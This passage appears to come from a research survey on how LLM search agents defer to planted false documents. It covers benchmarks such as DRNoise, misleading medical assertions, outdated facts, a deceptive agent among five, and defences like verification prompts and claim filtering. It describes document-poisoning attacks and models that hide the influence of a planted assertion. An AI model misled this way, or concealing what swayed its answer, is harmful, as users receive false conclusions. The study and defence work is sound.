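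We can use the bound on r to bound the rate of false answers, d, if we know how often the agent ignores a refutation. If δ₁ is at most ε, then d is at most 1 − (1 − ε)r. In the example with four searches, an agent that never ignores a refutation gives the false answer at most 64% of the time. This limit rises to 66% when ε is 0.08, the full-context rate, and to 86% when ε is 10/16, the rate in the complete-route runs.

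These ceilings describe the worst agent that fits the assumptions, one that gives the planted answer every time it stops without a refutation. A real agent may do better. The assumptions allow queries to depend on earlier results and a lucky search to complete several stages at once. But they require p to be above zero at every point before the refutation, and having the records in the collection doesn't guarantee this, since an agent that never searches for V-18 won't find the late delivery.

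### Perfect accuracy until the falsehood appears

*DRNoise* uses the same model to prove that an agent can be perfect in the clean condition and still give the false answer very often in the noisy one. The proof constructs an artificial task and an agent for it. Each of two evidence routes is a list of 2m numbers, all 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is the remainder when the sum of a route's numbers is divided by three. Both routes give the answer 0, but the false document states that it is 1.

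A search returns the next two numbers on a list. Until the agent has seen the whole list, the missing numbers could produce any of the three answers, so nothing refutes the false document before the last pair arrives. The agent always reads to the end if it has seen no stated answer. Otherwise, it stops with probability s before each new pair and repeats the document's answer. Whenever it finishes a list, it adds the numbers correctly and disregards the document.

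In the clean condition this agent is always right. In the noisy condition it must decide to continue m times in a row, so it gives the false answer with probability:

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.3, this comes to 30% for one stage, 51% for two and 76% for four. The agent needs a budget of at least m + 1 searches, because its first search returns only a directory and, in the noisy condition, the false document. Raising the budget above m + 1 has no further effect.

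This agent's weakness can't show up in the clean condition, because that condition contains no stated answer. The proof shows that high clean accuracy can't rule out that GPT-5.4 or any other real model works this way, but it doesn't show that any of them does.

### What the figures can and cannot tell us

The experimenters did not estimate s, p or m for any model, but their published counts allow a very rough estimate of the stopping rate. GPT-5.4 made about 450 searches in its 100 noisy runs, and after each one it either continued or answered. It stopped with the planted answer 87 times, or after about 19% of searches. This average includes decisions made after a refutation had turned up. Also, s is an upper bound across all unresolved situations, so it could be well above the average.

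Even if s were 20%, the other two quantities would still be unknown. Eight stages, each completed by a single search, would give a false-answer rate of 83%. Two stages with a one-in-six chance of progress per search would give 84%. Both are close to GPT-5.4's actual conditional deference of 84.0%. The second seems more realistic, because a refutation often needs only a couple of records, but the totals don't show which is correct. The paper cautions that its bounds don't apply directly to the published deference rates, which cover only a selected set of tasks.

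Other studies come closer to measuring when agents stop. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge at each turn whether an agent's evidence was clear and sufficient, across 28,493 runs of agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The untrained agent answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63.1% of runs, and agents trained by reinforcement learning did so in 35.3%. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any support. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the same benchmark as reporting 76.5% for trained agents, so the 35.3% is uncertain. These rates of answering without good evidence are for whole runs, so they are more like 1 − r than like s.

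Stopping also varies widely between agents. A small agent in *HALT* (2026) used its whole search budget on 78% to 88% of questions, so its s must have been close to zero. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely act on their own judgements of the evidence when deciding whether to stop. Telling one agent that it was allowed to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but no more selectively. A constant s may therefore describe some agents better than it appears to.

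The direct-true result doesn't fit the model exactly, because a report that names Brindle doesn't reduce m. The model counts only what the records establish, and the report is a rival claim that leaves Orison just as possible as before. The report could still lower deference by giving the agent another answer to choose when it stops without a refutation, and this alone might explain the result. If r stayed at 16% and GPT-5.4 never ignored a refutation, δ₀ would only have to fall from 100% to 43% to produce the observed rate of 35.8%. A δ₀ of 43% is close to the 50% expected if the agent chose between the two reports at random.

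Above all, the model doesn't say why a stated claim makes an agent stop. It takes the chance of stopping as given.

### When another search seems worthless

One possible reason comes from metareasoning, the study of how an agent should decide what to think about and for how long. Its basic rule, as *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) sets it out, is to stop when no further computation is worth its cost. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), which *DRNoise* cites for this perspective, defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of that computation and all later ones, assuming the agent chooses the later ones well.

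That value is usually too hard to calculate, so a common approximation treats each computation as if it were the last. This works well when every step helps less than the one before, but it leads an agent to stop too soon when the benefit comes only after several steps. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, although two or more would be. In their simplest test, an agent could make up to 29 observations, each with a penalty, before making a yes-or-no prediction. A learned rule that also considered the value of perfect information performed 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule.

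The supplier task has the same structure. Suppose an agent is 95% confident in the review that names Orison. Its next search would return the directory, which links Orison to V-18 but gives no reason to change the answer, so stopping after that search would gain the agent no accuracy. The search after it could reveal a late delivery. Suppose the two searches together always expose a false review, and the agent then guesses between the two remaining suppliers. Its accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points (half of 5%). An agent that looked two steps ahead would make both searches if the gain justified the effort, but one that looked only one step ahead would never make the first.

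Ordinary questions may encourage such short-sightedness. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) tested Search-R1 on 200 questions, limiting it to a fixed number of searches. The agent answered 18.5% correctly with no searches, 34% with one, 43% with two, 46% with three and 47% with four. On ten of the questions, it had the right answer but lost it by searching further. An agent trained on questions like these could reasonably learn that searches after the second add little. This is a conjecture, since neither *DRNoise* nor the metareasoning studies show that language models weigh their searches in this way. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes randomly assigning the same model different amounts of computation on the same problem and measuring how much each increase improves its chances, which would help test the conjecture.

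### When trusting the report is the better bet

An agent that accepts a report over its own derivation may be making the better choice. Suppose published reports are right 95% of the time and the agent carries out each step of a derivation correctly 97% of the time. An eight-step derivation is then right only 0.97⁸ ≈ 78% of the time, so an agent that has to choose between them should choose the report. The derivation would be more reliable only if the agent got each step right at least 99.4% of the time.

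Using the derivation to check the report wouldn't change this. If the two disagreed, the most likely explanation would be an error in one of the derivation's eight steps. With the same figures, the chance that the report is right and the derivation wrong is 0.95 × 0.22, or about 21%, while the chance that the report is wrong and the derivation right is 0.05 × 0.78, or about 4%. When the two disagree, the report would still be right at least 80% of the time. An agent that knew this beforehand would have no reason to search for the records.

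The assumed 78% is also close to GPT-5.4's success rate as a search agent. It solved about 82% of the clean tasks, well short of 95%.

People rely on the word of others in much the same way. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that most philosophers regard testimony as an important source of knowledge, perhaps the only way to know as much as we think we do. They disagree about what justifies relying on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) contrasts reductionists, who think trust in testimony must rest on other sources such as perception, memory and inference, with anti-reductionists, who think testimony is a source of justification in its own right. Anti-reductionists typically allow a hearer to believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. An agent that has read the review and found nothing against it is in roughly the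 same position as a hearer with no reason to doubt.

I. J. Good's result on the value of evidence doesn't defeat this argument unless some of the figures above are wrong. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains Good's proof that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. This seems to favor searching further in *DRNoise*, which scores only the answer and doesn't penalize searching. But evidence that could never change the decision has no value even when it is free, and with the figures above the derivation couldn't change it.

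The 97% figure is too low for GPT-5.4, which solved 100 out of 100 tasks when given all the records. Even the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, 96.3%, implies about 99.5% per step for an eight-step derivation. Missing records are its main problem as a search agent, but they matter much less for a refutation, which can rest on just two records. Suppose the agent reads that Orison is V-18 and that a V-18 delivery was late. At 99.5% per step, the chance that the review is still right falls from 95% to about 15%, even if every misreading would produce a false refutation. Two searches could change the answer after all, and they take little compute, so by Good's reasoning they are worth making.

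The 95% figure is doubtful too. It might hold for all the reports on some subject, but an agent reads the ones a search engine selects, not a random sample, and anyone who wants to mislead the agent can write a page to match the question. *CAVEAT* (2026) makes a similar point about shopping agents. Stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample, but not if the site decides what appears first. In the paper's hardest setting, a recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 50 times, and each time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of products.

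GPT-5.4's behaviour is also hard to explain as a sensible bet on reliability. It followed the anonymous, hedged forum post on 54% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Following such posts would be a better bet than the agent's own research only if they were right more than about 80% of the time. The agent may overestimate their reliability, or it may judge it correctly and fail to act on that judgement. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark separates these two errors, but *DRNoise* does not. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence, which gives some support to the second possibility.

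Adopting the trade review's claim after a refutation is the hardest behaviour to defend. When GPT-5.4 received all the records at once, it nearly always sided with them over the review. Assuming that the review is almost never wrong could justify the adoption, but it would have given GPT-5.4 the same reason to follow the review there. Suspecting that a later document corrects the delivery log would be a reason for a search agent to search again, but it can't excuse the answer in the April supplier run, where further searching turned up no such correction.

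## Stated answers when all the text is in front of the model

GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on eight of the 100 *DRNoise* tasks even with all the records in its context, so the effort of searching can't explain those eight. Several other experiments also give the model its text at the start. Models deferred to the stated answer far more than 8% of the time in some of these experiments and less in one, depending largely on what the model could check the answer against and whether it reasoned again before answering.

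### A bare assertion against fabricated evidence

A falsehood can state an answer or give a reason for one. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two by adding one sentence after the answer options of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version, the sentence asserted that a wrong option was correct and gave no medical content. In another, it made a false medical claim that supported the same wrong option. For one question, the assertion was that the clinical guideline gives B as the correct answer, and the false medical claim was that revised guidelines have cut the required duration of mania to five days, which makes bipolar I the best fit.

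All three models chose the wrong option more often after the bare assertion. The table gives the percentage of questions on which they chose it.

| Model | No added sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 | 27.2 |

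GPT-5.4 answered 6,735 of the questions correctly without an added sentence. It switched to the suggested wrong option on 16.6% of these after the fabricated evidence and on 43.5% after the assertion. The second rate is more than five times the conditional deference, which is the same measure, in the full-context condition of *DRNoise*. This is probably because *DRNoise* supplies records that refute the false answer, while a model that reads a false medical assertion has only the facts of the case and its own training to check it against.

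The difference between assertion and evidence is largest for GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the three models. A model that knows more medicine can recognise more fabricated claims as false, but a bare assertion contains no medical claim to check. The difference may therefore partly measure how well a model rejects bad evidence, as well as how strongly a stated answer influences the model. When the added sentence favoured the correct option, the assertion beat the evidence by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, which fits this explanation. However, the models chose the correct option more than 88% of the time in those tests, which left little room for a larger difference.

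The supposed source of the assertion mattered even more than its form. An assertion attributed to a guideline or another authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points. An assertion with no source raised it by 53, and one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. The benchmark did not assign sources to questions at random, but the mix of questions is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Naming an answer is therefore not enough to make GPT-5.4 choose it. The version without a source was "The correct answer is D", printed below the options, which a model could easily treat as an answer key.

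The study compares two falsehoods, not a falsehood with a derived truth. It shows that a false sentence is more persuasive when it states an answer than when it gives a reason for one, at least in a single exchange. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that earlier research on persuasion suggests evidence may work better than assertion in longer conversations.

### Late and early influence on the reasoning

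The models rarely told the reader about the assertion. On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model check whether each response mentioned the added sentence. In the order of the table, the three models left out the assertion in 73%, 93% and 87% of responses, and the fabricated evidence in 10%, 54% and 52%. The reasoning traces of the two open models left out the added sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. GPT-5.4's trace is hidden from users.

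However, the test for a mention was stricter for assertions than for evidence. A response counted as mentioning the evidence if it repeated the medical claim, even as the model's own knowledge. It counted as mentioning the assertion only if it referred to the suggestion itself, so a response that just concluded "D" after a prompt suggesting "D" counted as silent. Even so, 61% to 88% of the responses that were silent about an assertion had adopted the suggested option, compared with 2% to 15% of those that were silent about fabricated evidence.

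To find where the added sentence begins to influence the reasoning, the experimenters took 40 traces in which the 14-billion-parameter model reached the suggested answer without mentioning that sentence. Half followed an assertion and half fabricated evidence. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the opening part to the same question without the added sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still reached the wrong answer, the opening part must already have been leading it there.

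The chance of the wrong answer reached one half about 35% of the way through the median trace with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through with an assertion. False evidence seems to alter the reasoning from early on, while an assertion seems to leave most of it intact and change the conclusion. The April supplier run in *DRNoise* outwardly resembles the assertion case, because GPT-5.4 collected the records that favoured Palisade and then answered "Rook Machining". But 40 traces from one small model are weak evidence, and there were no traces from unaltered questions to show whether a model also commits late to answers that no one has suggested.

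### An old statement and a newer hint

The medical prompts do not include the facts that would refute the false sentence. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which later text does refute an earlier statement, but only by implication. One user tells an assistant that they live in Seattle and later talks about arranging utilities at a flat they have just rented in Portland. Another user says that they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The Portland remark, like the Seattle one, is about where the user lives, while the broken leg bears on cycling only through a further inference.

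The benchmark has 400 such pairs, half of each type. Chao and colleagues placed each pair in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, filled mostly with unrelated conversations, and gave the models the history directly. They asked three questions about each pair. A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds. A loaded question assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. A practical question, such as a request for a commuting plan, mentions neither remark but depends on the newer one. The table gives the percentage of answers that accounted for the change.

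| Question | Link between the remarks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | same fact | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 |
| Direct | further inference | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 |
| Loaded | same fact | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Loaded | further inference | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Practical | same fact | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Practical | further inference | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| Average | | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 |

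Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score of the nine models, and only a memory system that Chao and colleagues built for the purpose did better. Gemini's score may be slightly inflated because it also wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model graded the answers, although the grades agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time.

When given a direct and a loaded question about the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change on 92% of the direct questions but accepted the outdated fact on 70% of the loaded ones. So on at least 62% of these pairs, it recognised the change when asked directly but still accepted the old statement when that statement was built into the question. An inability to infer the change can't explain those failures.

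Some of them may not be clear errors, though. A loaded question comes after both remarks, so a model could take it as news that the user is cycling again. Some of the hints are also weak. In one pair, a user who had got used to living in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The intended inference is that the user has moved, but the user could be on a trip.

*STALE* also has no version in which the user states the change outright, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the hint and how much from the length of the history. Length was clearly not the main obstacle for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 92% on the direct questions about the same fact. It could well have been the main obstacle for GPT-5.4, which got 35%.

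### Newer remarks that a system finds and does not use

Chao and colleagues also tested memory systems, which save facts from past conversations and search them when a question arrives. The best existing one, LightMem, averaged 17.8%. Its search returned the newer remark for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions and 67.8% of the practical ones. When the search returned that remark, LightMem still failed on 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of loaded questions and 78.6% of practical questions.

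The order of the results explains only part of this. LightMem failed more often on the practical questions, even though the old fact came first for only 25.5% of them, compared with 88.2% of the direct ones. It could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when the newer remark first arrived. The three stored entries closest to that remark included the old fact in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old facts as needing an update. It then kept both facts without marking which was current. These rates are for LightMem running on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that averaged 8.7% by itself, so a current model would probably do better.

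Measurements inside two Qwen3.5 models suggest that they also leave the conflict unresolved until they process the question. The models attended little to the older conversation while processing the newer one, but attended clearly to both while processing the question. On practical questions, correct answers were associated with relatively more attention to the newer conversation. This is only a correlation, from at most 20 examples per group.

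### A conclusion that the model has already written

In a long task, the stated answer may come from the model's own earlier reasoning. Li, Shi and Li (2026) created such conflicts in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, using questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They made a second version of the paragraphs that led to a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model reasoned from one version and then had to answer with the other version in front of it. The earlier reasoning stated one answer outright, while the current paragraphs supported another that the model had to work out.

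Each model answered in two ways. In a continuation, it received the current paragraphs followed by its old reasoning, and answered directly from the end of that reasoning. In a separate call, it received the old reasoning as ordinary text followed by the current paragraphs, and answered with its reasoning mode off. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the answer followed the current evidence, for two sets of questions.

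| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate call | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 78.0 | 11.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 74.2 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 60.1 | 10.7 | 40.7 |

The old reasoning and the evidence were the same in both arrangements, so how much a stated conclusion influences a model depends heavily on how the model receives it. Much of the difference comes from order. When the separate call put the evidence first and the old reasoning last, 60% to 91% of the gap disappeared for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B. For gpt-oss-20b, the change closed only 7 points of a 54-point gap on HotpotQA and 20 points of a 50-point gap on MuSiQue. Zhu and colleagues' agents were likewise most likely to adopt a false conclusion when they read it just before writing. Telling the models that the reasoning was their own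 did not make them rely on it more.

The conclusion of a reasoning trace seems to matter more than the argument for it. For two Qwen3 models, accuracy with only the last line of the trace was within 2 percentage points of accuracy with the whole trace. Li and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph while leaving all the evidence in place. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. In 27.5% to 41.8% of the altered cases, the model answered with the inserted title.

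This pull almost disappeared when Qwen3-14B reasoned again from the current evidence, with its old reasoning supplied as notes that might be outdated or wrong. It followed the evidence in 86.6% of the HotpotQA conflicts and the old conclusion in 4.4%. It had been right 90.2% of the time when it first reasoned from the same evidence. Telling the model to check the old reasoning against the evidence did not help. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of conflicts with that instruction and 14.1% without it, but it had no new round of reasoning in which to do the checking.

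These are small models, and Li and colleagues kept only the cases in which the reasoning contained a clearly stated answer. Size alone helps somewhat. On the HotpotQA conflicts common to all four Qwen3 models, the share of continuations that followed the evidence rose from 8.7% for the smallest model to 21.4% for the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that answered only by separate call, followed the evidence in 58.4% of its own conflicts.

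### One false witness among five

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) divided the evidence among five agents. Their test, ForesightSafety-TIDE, has 120 stories in which characters move an object, and each agent sees only some of the moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Two characters, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. The agents read one another's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote on where the object is. In the deceptive condition, Hannah knows where the turnip is but gives a false account that ends with the turnip in the green bottle.

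Across teams built from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Grok 4.5, a majority of the other four agents found the right place in 72.50% of honest runs and 14.17% of deceptive ones. In about half of the failed deceptive runs, a majority chose the false place, and the rest ended without agreement on any place. Roughly 85% of the gap had already appeared when the agents voted after reading the testimony and before any discussion, so most of the damage came from reading one false statement among several true ones.

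The three agents who had not seen the last move mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often. But 70.7% of their statements endorsed the place named in the false testimony, and only 25.4% endorsed the one named by the honest witness. Because the honest witness reported the real last move, this looks like a preference for a stated falsehood over a stated truth.

The two accounts don't always conflict, however. In a third of the stories, the deceiver adds a move after the real last one. Lucas can truthfully report that the turnip went back to the pantry, and Hannah can claim that it later returned to the bottle. The others may have no reason to think that nothing happened after Lucas's report, which they would need to reject her claim. In the terms used for search agents, their pooled evidence identifies the right place if the false account is absent, but may not refute that account.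 Invented moves did the most damage of the three kinds of deception, but believing them may sometimes have been reasonable, when nobody had cause to doubt the witness.

Yan and colleagues also removed the deceiver before the discussion. With GPT-5.5, when the missing agent's testimony was left blank, the remaining four agents found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories, so they had enough evidence without that agent. When the missing agent left a false testimony behind, they found the right place in 37. This is close to the *DRNoise* comparison of the same records with and without one false document, except that no agent had to search. The agents had little opportunity for long reasoning, since the experimenters set reasoning to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 and turned it off for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

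Three observers who had seen none of the moves read the record of the discussions afterwards. They chose the right place in 32 runs, about as many as the participants did (31), but chose the false one in 18, far fewer than the participants' 51.

### Facts that share no words with the question

Search engines favour documents that repeat the question's words, and a model may do the same when it reads a long text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, tested this by hiding a sentence that shares as few words as possible with the question. In one example, the model must work out which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish, from a sentence stating that Stuart has been vegan for years. At 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

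Those models are now old, and some newer ones handle much longer texts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested models on questions that require two facts from different places in up to a million characters of text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% right at every length. The surrounding facts were unrelated to the questions, which made the relevant ones easier to find. Still, strong models can clearly combine facts from different parts of a text, so an inability to do this doesn't explain their failures.

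Finding those facts by search was much harder. Banerjee and colleagues tested 50 questions about news articles. The top ten search results included at least one required fact for 82% of questions, but all the required facts for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from those results and 86% when it received all the necessary articles mixed with 20 others. The comparison isn't exact, because the search covered 609 articles.

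None of these tests includes a rival answer, but two others vary the irrelevant material. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the necessary passage in the text and added other passages from the *NoLiMa* benchmark. Passages that a retriever had selected for the question lowered the score more than the same number of random ones. A search agent's context consists mostly of such passages. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the length at about 20,000 tokens and found that wrong records in the same format as the right one hurt performance more than records with similar names. This suggests that a trade review among ledgers and logs should be a fairly weak distraction for a model that has all the records, and in *DRNoise* it lowered GPT-5.4's score by only nine points.

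### How much pull remains without a search

A stated answer can mislead a model even when it has nothing left to look up, but how often this happens varies. Models followed the stated answer least often when the text contained a full case against it and they reasoned through that case, as in the full-context condition of *DRNoise* and Qwen3-14B's fresh reasoning. They followed it much more often when the text contained no refutation, as in the medical questions, or when they answered directly from a conclusion already in the text. If models do have a general preference for stated answers, reasoning afresh from complete evidence overcomes most of it.

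The studies differ on how much a claim's poor source keeps the model from following it. GPT-5.4 almost completely ignored a medical answer that came from a patient, yet as a search agent it often followed an anonymous, hedged forum post. In the medical test the model usually had an answer of its own to use instead, while a search agent that rejected the forum post had to keep searching for one. This suggests that even a weak claim influences a model more when finding an alternative takes more work, though the two tests also differ in subject and wording.

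GPT-5.4's results on *DRNoise* and *STALE* are harder to reconcile. With all the text in its context, the model solved most *DRNoise* tasks despite the false document but did badly on *STALE*. The *DRNoise* questions list the conditions to check, and the model receives about 18 documents. Most *STALE* questions give no sign that anything has changed, and the relevant remark may be anywhere in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. But the wording of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 scored only 9% when asked directly whether the old fact still held in cases where the change required a further inference.

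A small change to *STALE* would measure the effect of directness much better than any of these comparisons. At the same point in the same history, the user could say outright that they no longer live in Seattle, and the models could answer the same three questions. Any improvement would show how much worse the models had done because the newer fact was only implied. If the models still accepted the old address whenever a question assumed it, stating the truth as plainly as the outdated fact would not be enough to correct them.

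## Instructions and designs that make a system check the records

The easiest remedy is to add a few lines to the prompt without changing the documents or the search engine. *DRNoise* tests three such additions on GPT-5.4 in the noisy condition.

The mildest instruction is a general request that the agent verify that the documents it retrieved support its answer, and keep searching for confirmation instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. Another instruction warns the agent that some documents may be high-level summaries that state an answer outright, and tells it to check any such answer against the underlying records and follow the records if the two disagree. The strictest instruction also gives records priority and requires the agent to retrieve and cite at least two independent records before answering.

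| Added instruction | Noisy accuracy (of 100) | Planted answers on the 81 tasks solved in the clean condition | Conditional deference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 68 | 84.0 |
| General request to verify | 28 | 56 | 69.1 |
| Warning about summaries | 67 | 16 | 19.8 |
| Two records required | 64 | 17 | 21.0 |

The general request probably does little because it doesn't specify what kind of document counts as support, so the false document satisfies it. An agent that has read the ProcurementPulse review already has a document that supports "Orison", and another search using the question's words will return the same review.

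The warning about summaries removed 76% of the planted answers, while a report stating the truth removed 57%. The warning neither stated the truth nor brought the scattered records together, so on most tasks GPT-5.4 could find enough in the records once it had a reason to look. Much of its deference therefore reflects its default behavior rather than a lack of ability. The published results give only accuracy and deference for these runs, so we can't tell whether the agent searched for longer or simply gave the review less weight. In the stopping model, searching for longer would raise the chance of finding a refutation, while giving the review less weight would make the false answer less likely whether or not the agent found one.

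Requiring two records brought no further gain. The difference of three tasks is about as large as the normal variation between runs. Two records are also far fewer than the eight or so in a full route, so an agent could cite the vendor directory and one punctual V-18 delivery and still answer "Orison".

### What the warning gives away

The experimenters describe the two stronger instructions as "attack-aware recovery probes", not defences. In this benchmark, every record is true, and the only document that states an answer gives a false one. An instruction to distrust summaries and believe records therefore identifies the false document for the agent. An agent that obeyed it by ignoring every direct statement would be back in the clean condition, where GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks. With the warning, GPT-5.4 solved 67, so the warning didn't fully restore its accuracy.

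*DRNoise* reports no results for cases where the summary is right or where no records exist. Both cases are common outside the benchmark. An audited annual report may correct a ledger that counted an invoice twice, and an agent that always follows the ledger would reject the better source. For many questions, a news article may be the only document available. The strictest instruction would forbid the agent to answer from it, however reliable the publisher.

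Whether the warning is worth using depends on how often summaries are false. It gained 55 points when the summary was false. Suppose it costs c points when the summary is true, because the agent rejects a right answer or gets lost in the records. If f is the share of summaries that are false, the warning raises overall accuracy only when:

55f > c(1 − f)

If 5% of summaries are false, the warning helps overall only if c is below about 2.9 points. If 20% are false, it still helps overall if c is 13 points. Nobody has measured c for these instructions. One could measure it by running the same tasks with the true reports from the direct-true condition and without the false documents, once with the warning and once without it.

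### Checking during research and after it

Zhu and colleagues' framework for writing false documents, MisKnow-Agent, produced 5,933 of them, and a single one was enough to mislead the agents in more than half of their reports. The defensive prompt they test tells the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, without identifying any kind of document as suspect. The agent should rely on a claim that affects the conclusion only if a primary source or several independent sources support it, and should qualify or leave out claims with weaker support. Sources that repeat the same unsupported claim don't count as independent.

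The other defence starts after the agent has written its report. A second agent, running on the same model, lists the claims that matter to the conclusion and searches for evidence on each. It keeps a claim if the evidence supports it, corrects it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise qualifies or removes it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the prompt, the second agent, and the two combined in DeerFlow, with up to three false documents per run. The table gives the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

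| Defence | Range across three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76 | 76 |
| Prompt | 37–57 | 57 |
| Second agent | 20–58 | 58 |
| Both | 15–62 | 62 |

Combining the two defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination did slightly worse than either defence alone, though a difference of four or five reports in 100 could be chance. The prompt had a moderate effect on every model, as the general request in *DRNoise* did, even though this prompt states what counts as support.

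Before the experiment, five models with search access, including the three used here, had judged every one of these documents false. Their agreement overstates how reliably they detect falsehoods, because Zhu and colleagues discarded any document on which the five disagreed. Still, each model used as the second agent could recognise these falsehoods in a separate check, but often failed to correct them in a report.

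One likely reason is that the two checks searched different collections. The experimenters never published the false documents on the web, so an ordinary web search during the first check couldn't return copies of them as support. The second agent searched the collection that contained them, so it could look up a false claim, find the document it came from and mark the claim as supported. Such a check needs either a source of evidence that doesn't contain the falsehood or a rule against counting the original document as its own confirmation.

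The agent program itself also made some difference. Without any defence, adoption averaged 67% in DeerFlow and 55% in WebThinker. Zhu and colleagues split each rate into two factors:

adoption = share of runs that retrieved a false document × share of those runs that adopted its conclusion

With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a false document in 94% of runs and WebThinker in 72%, which explains 17 points of the 21-point gap between them. With Qwen3.5-397B, both programs retrieved a false document in almost every run, and the 10-point gap arose after retrieval. Only the Intern-S1-Pro gap was statistically significant.

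WebThinker breaks the question into narrower queries, condenses what it finds into notes and drafts the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may filter out some of the false material. But condensing could just as easily drop a single log entry that refutes a claim, so it isn't clearly an advantage when the truth has to be derived from records.

### Keeping claims that other documents support

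A system can also filter the evidence before the model writes anything. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that true claims tend to recur across sources, while false ones tend to contradict other material. The system takes 20 retrieved passages and treats each sentence as a claim. It then compares pairs of sentences from different passages, using a small model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. To save time, it skips pairs in which fewer than 62% of the words in the shorter sentence also occur in the longer one.

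For the leading claims, the system also searches for counter-evidence. It then gives every claim a score:

score = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

Here n is the number of other claims that support this one. Trust depends on the type of website, from 0.2 for a forum to 0.9 for an encyclopedia. Relevance is the search engine's score for the passage, scaled so that the top passage gets 1. The first supporting claim adds 0.69 to the score, about twice as much as moving from the least to the most trusted type of site.

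Next, the system removes claims whose contradictions outweigh their score and their support. If the remaining claims come from fewer than two websites, or almost all contradict one another, the language model gets no documents and answers from memory. Otherwise, it receives only those claims.

Eletter and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions that need long answers. They made false passages by lightly editing true ones, for example by changing a date or inventing a committee. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score, out of 100.

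| Retrieved passages | Ordinary retrieval | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 |

Without any retrieval, the model scored 75.9. When all the passages were false, MIRAGE blocked them every time, so its score of 78.0 comes from the model's memory and a more cautious prompt. Relying on memory is useful for questions such as who Alan Turing was, but it would not help with the supplier question, which no model can answer that way.

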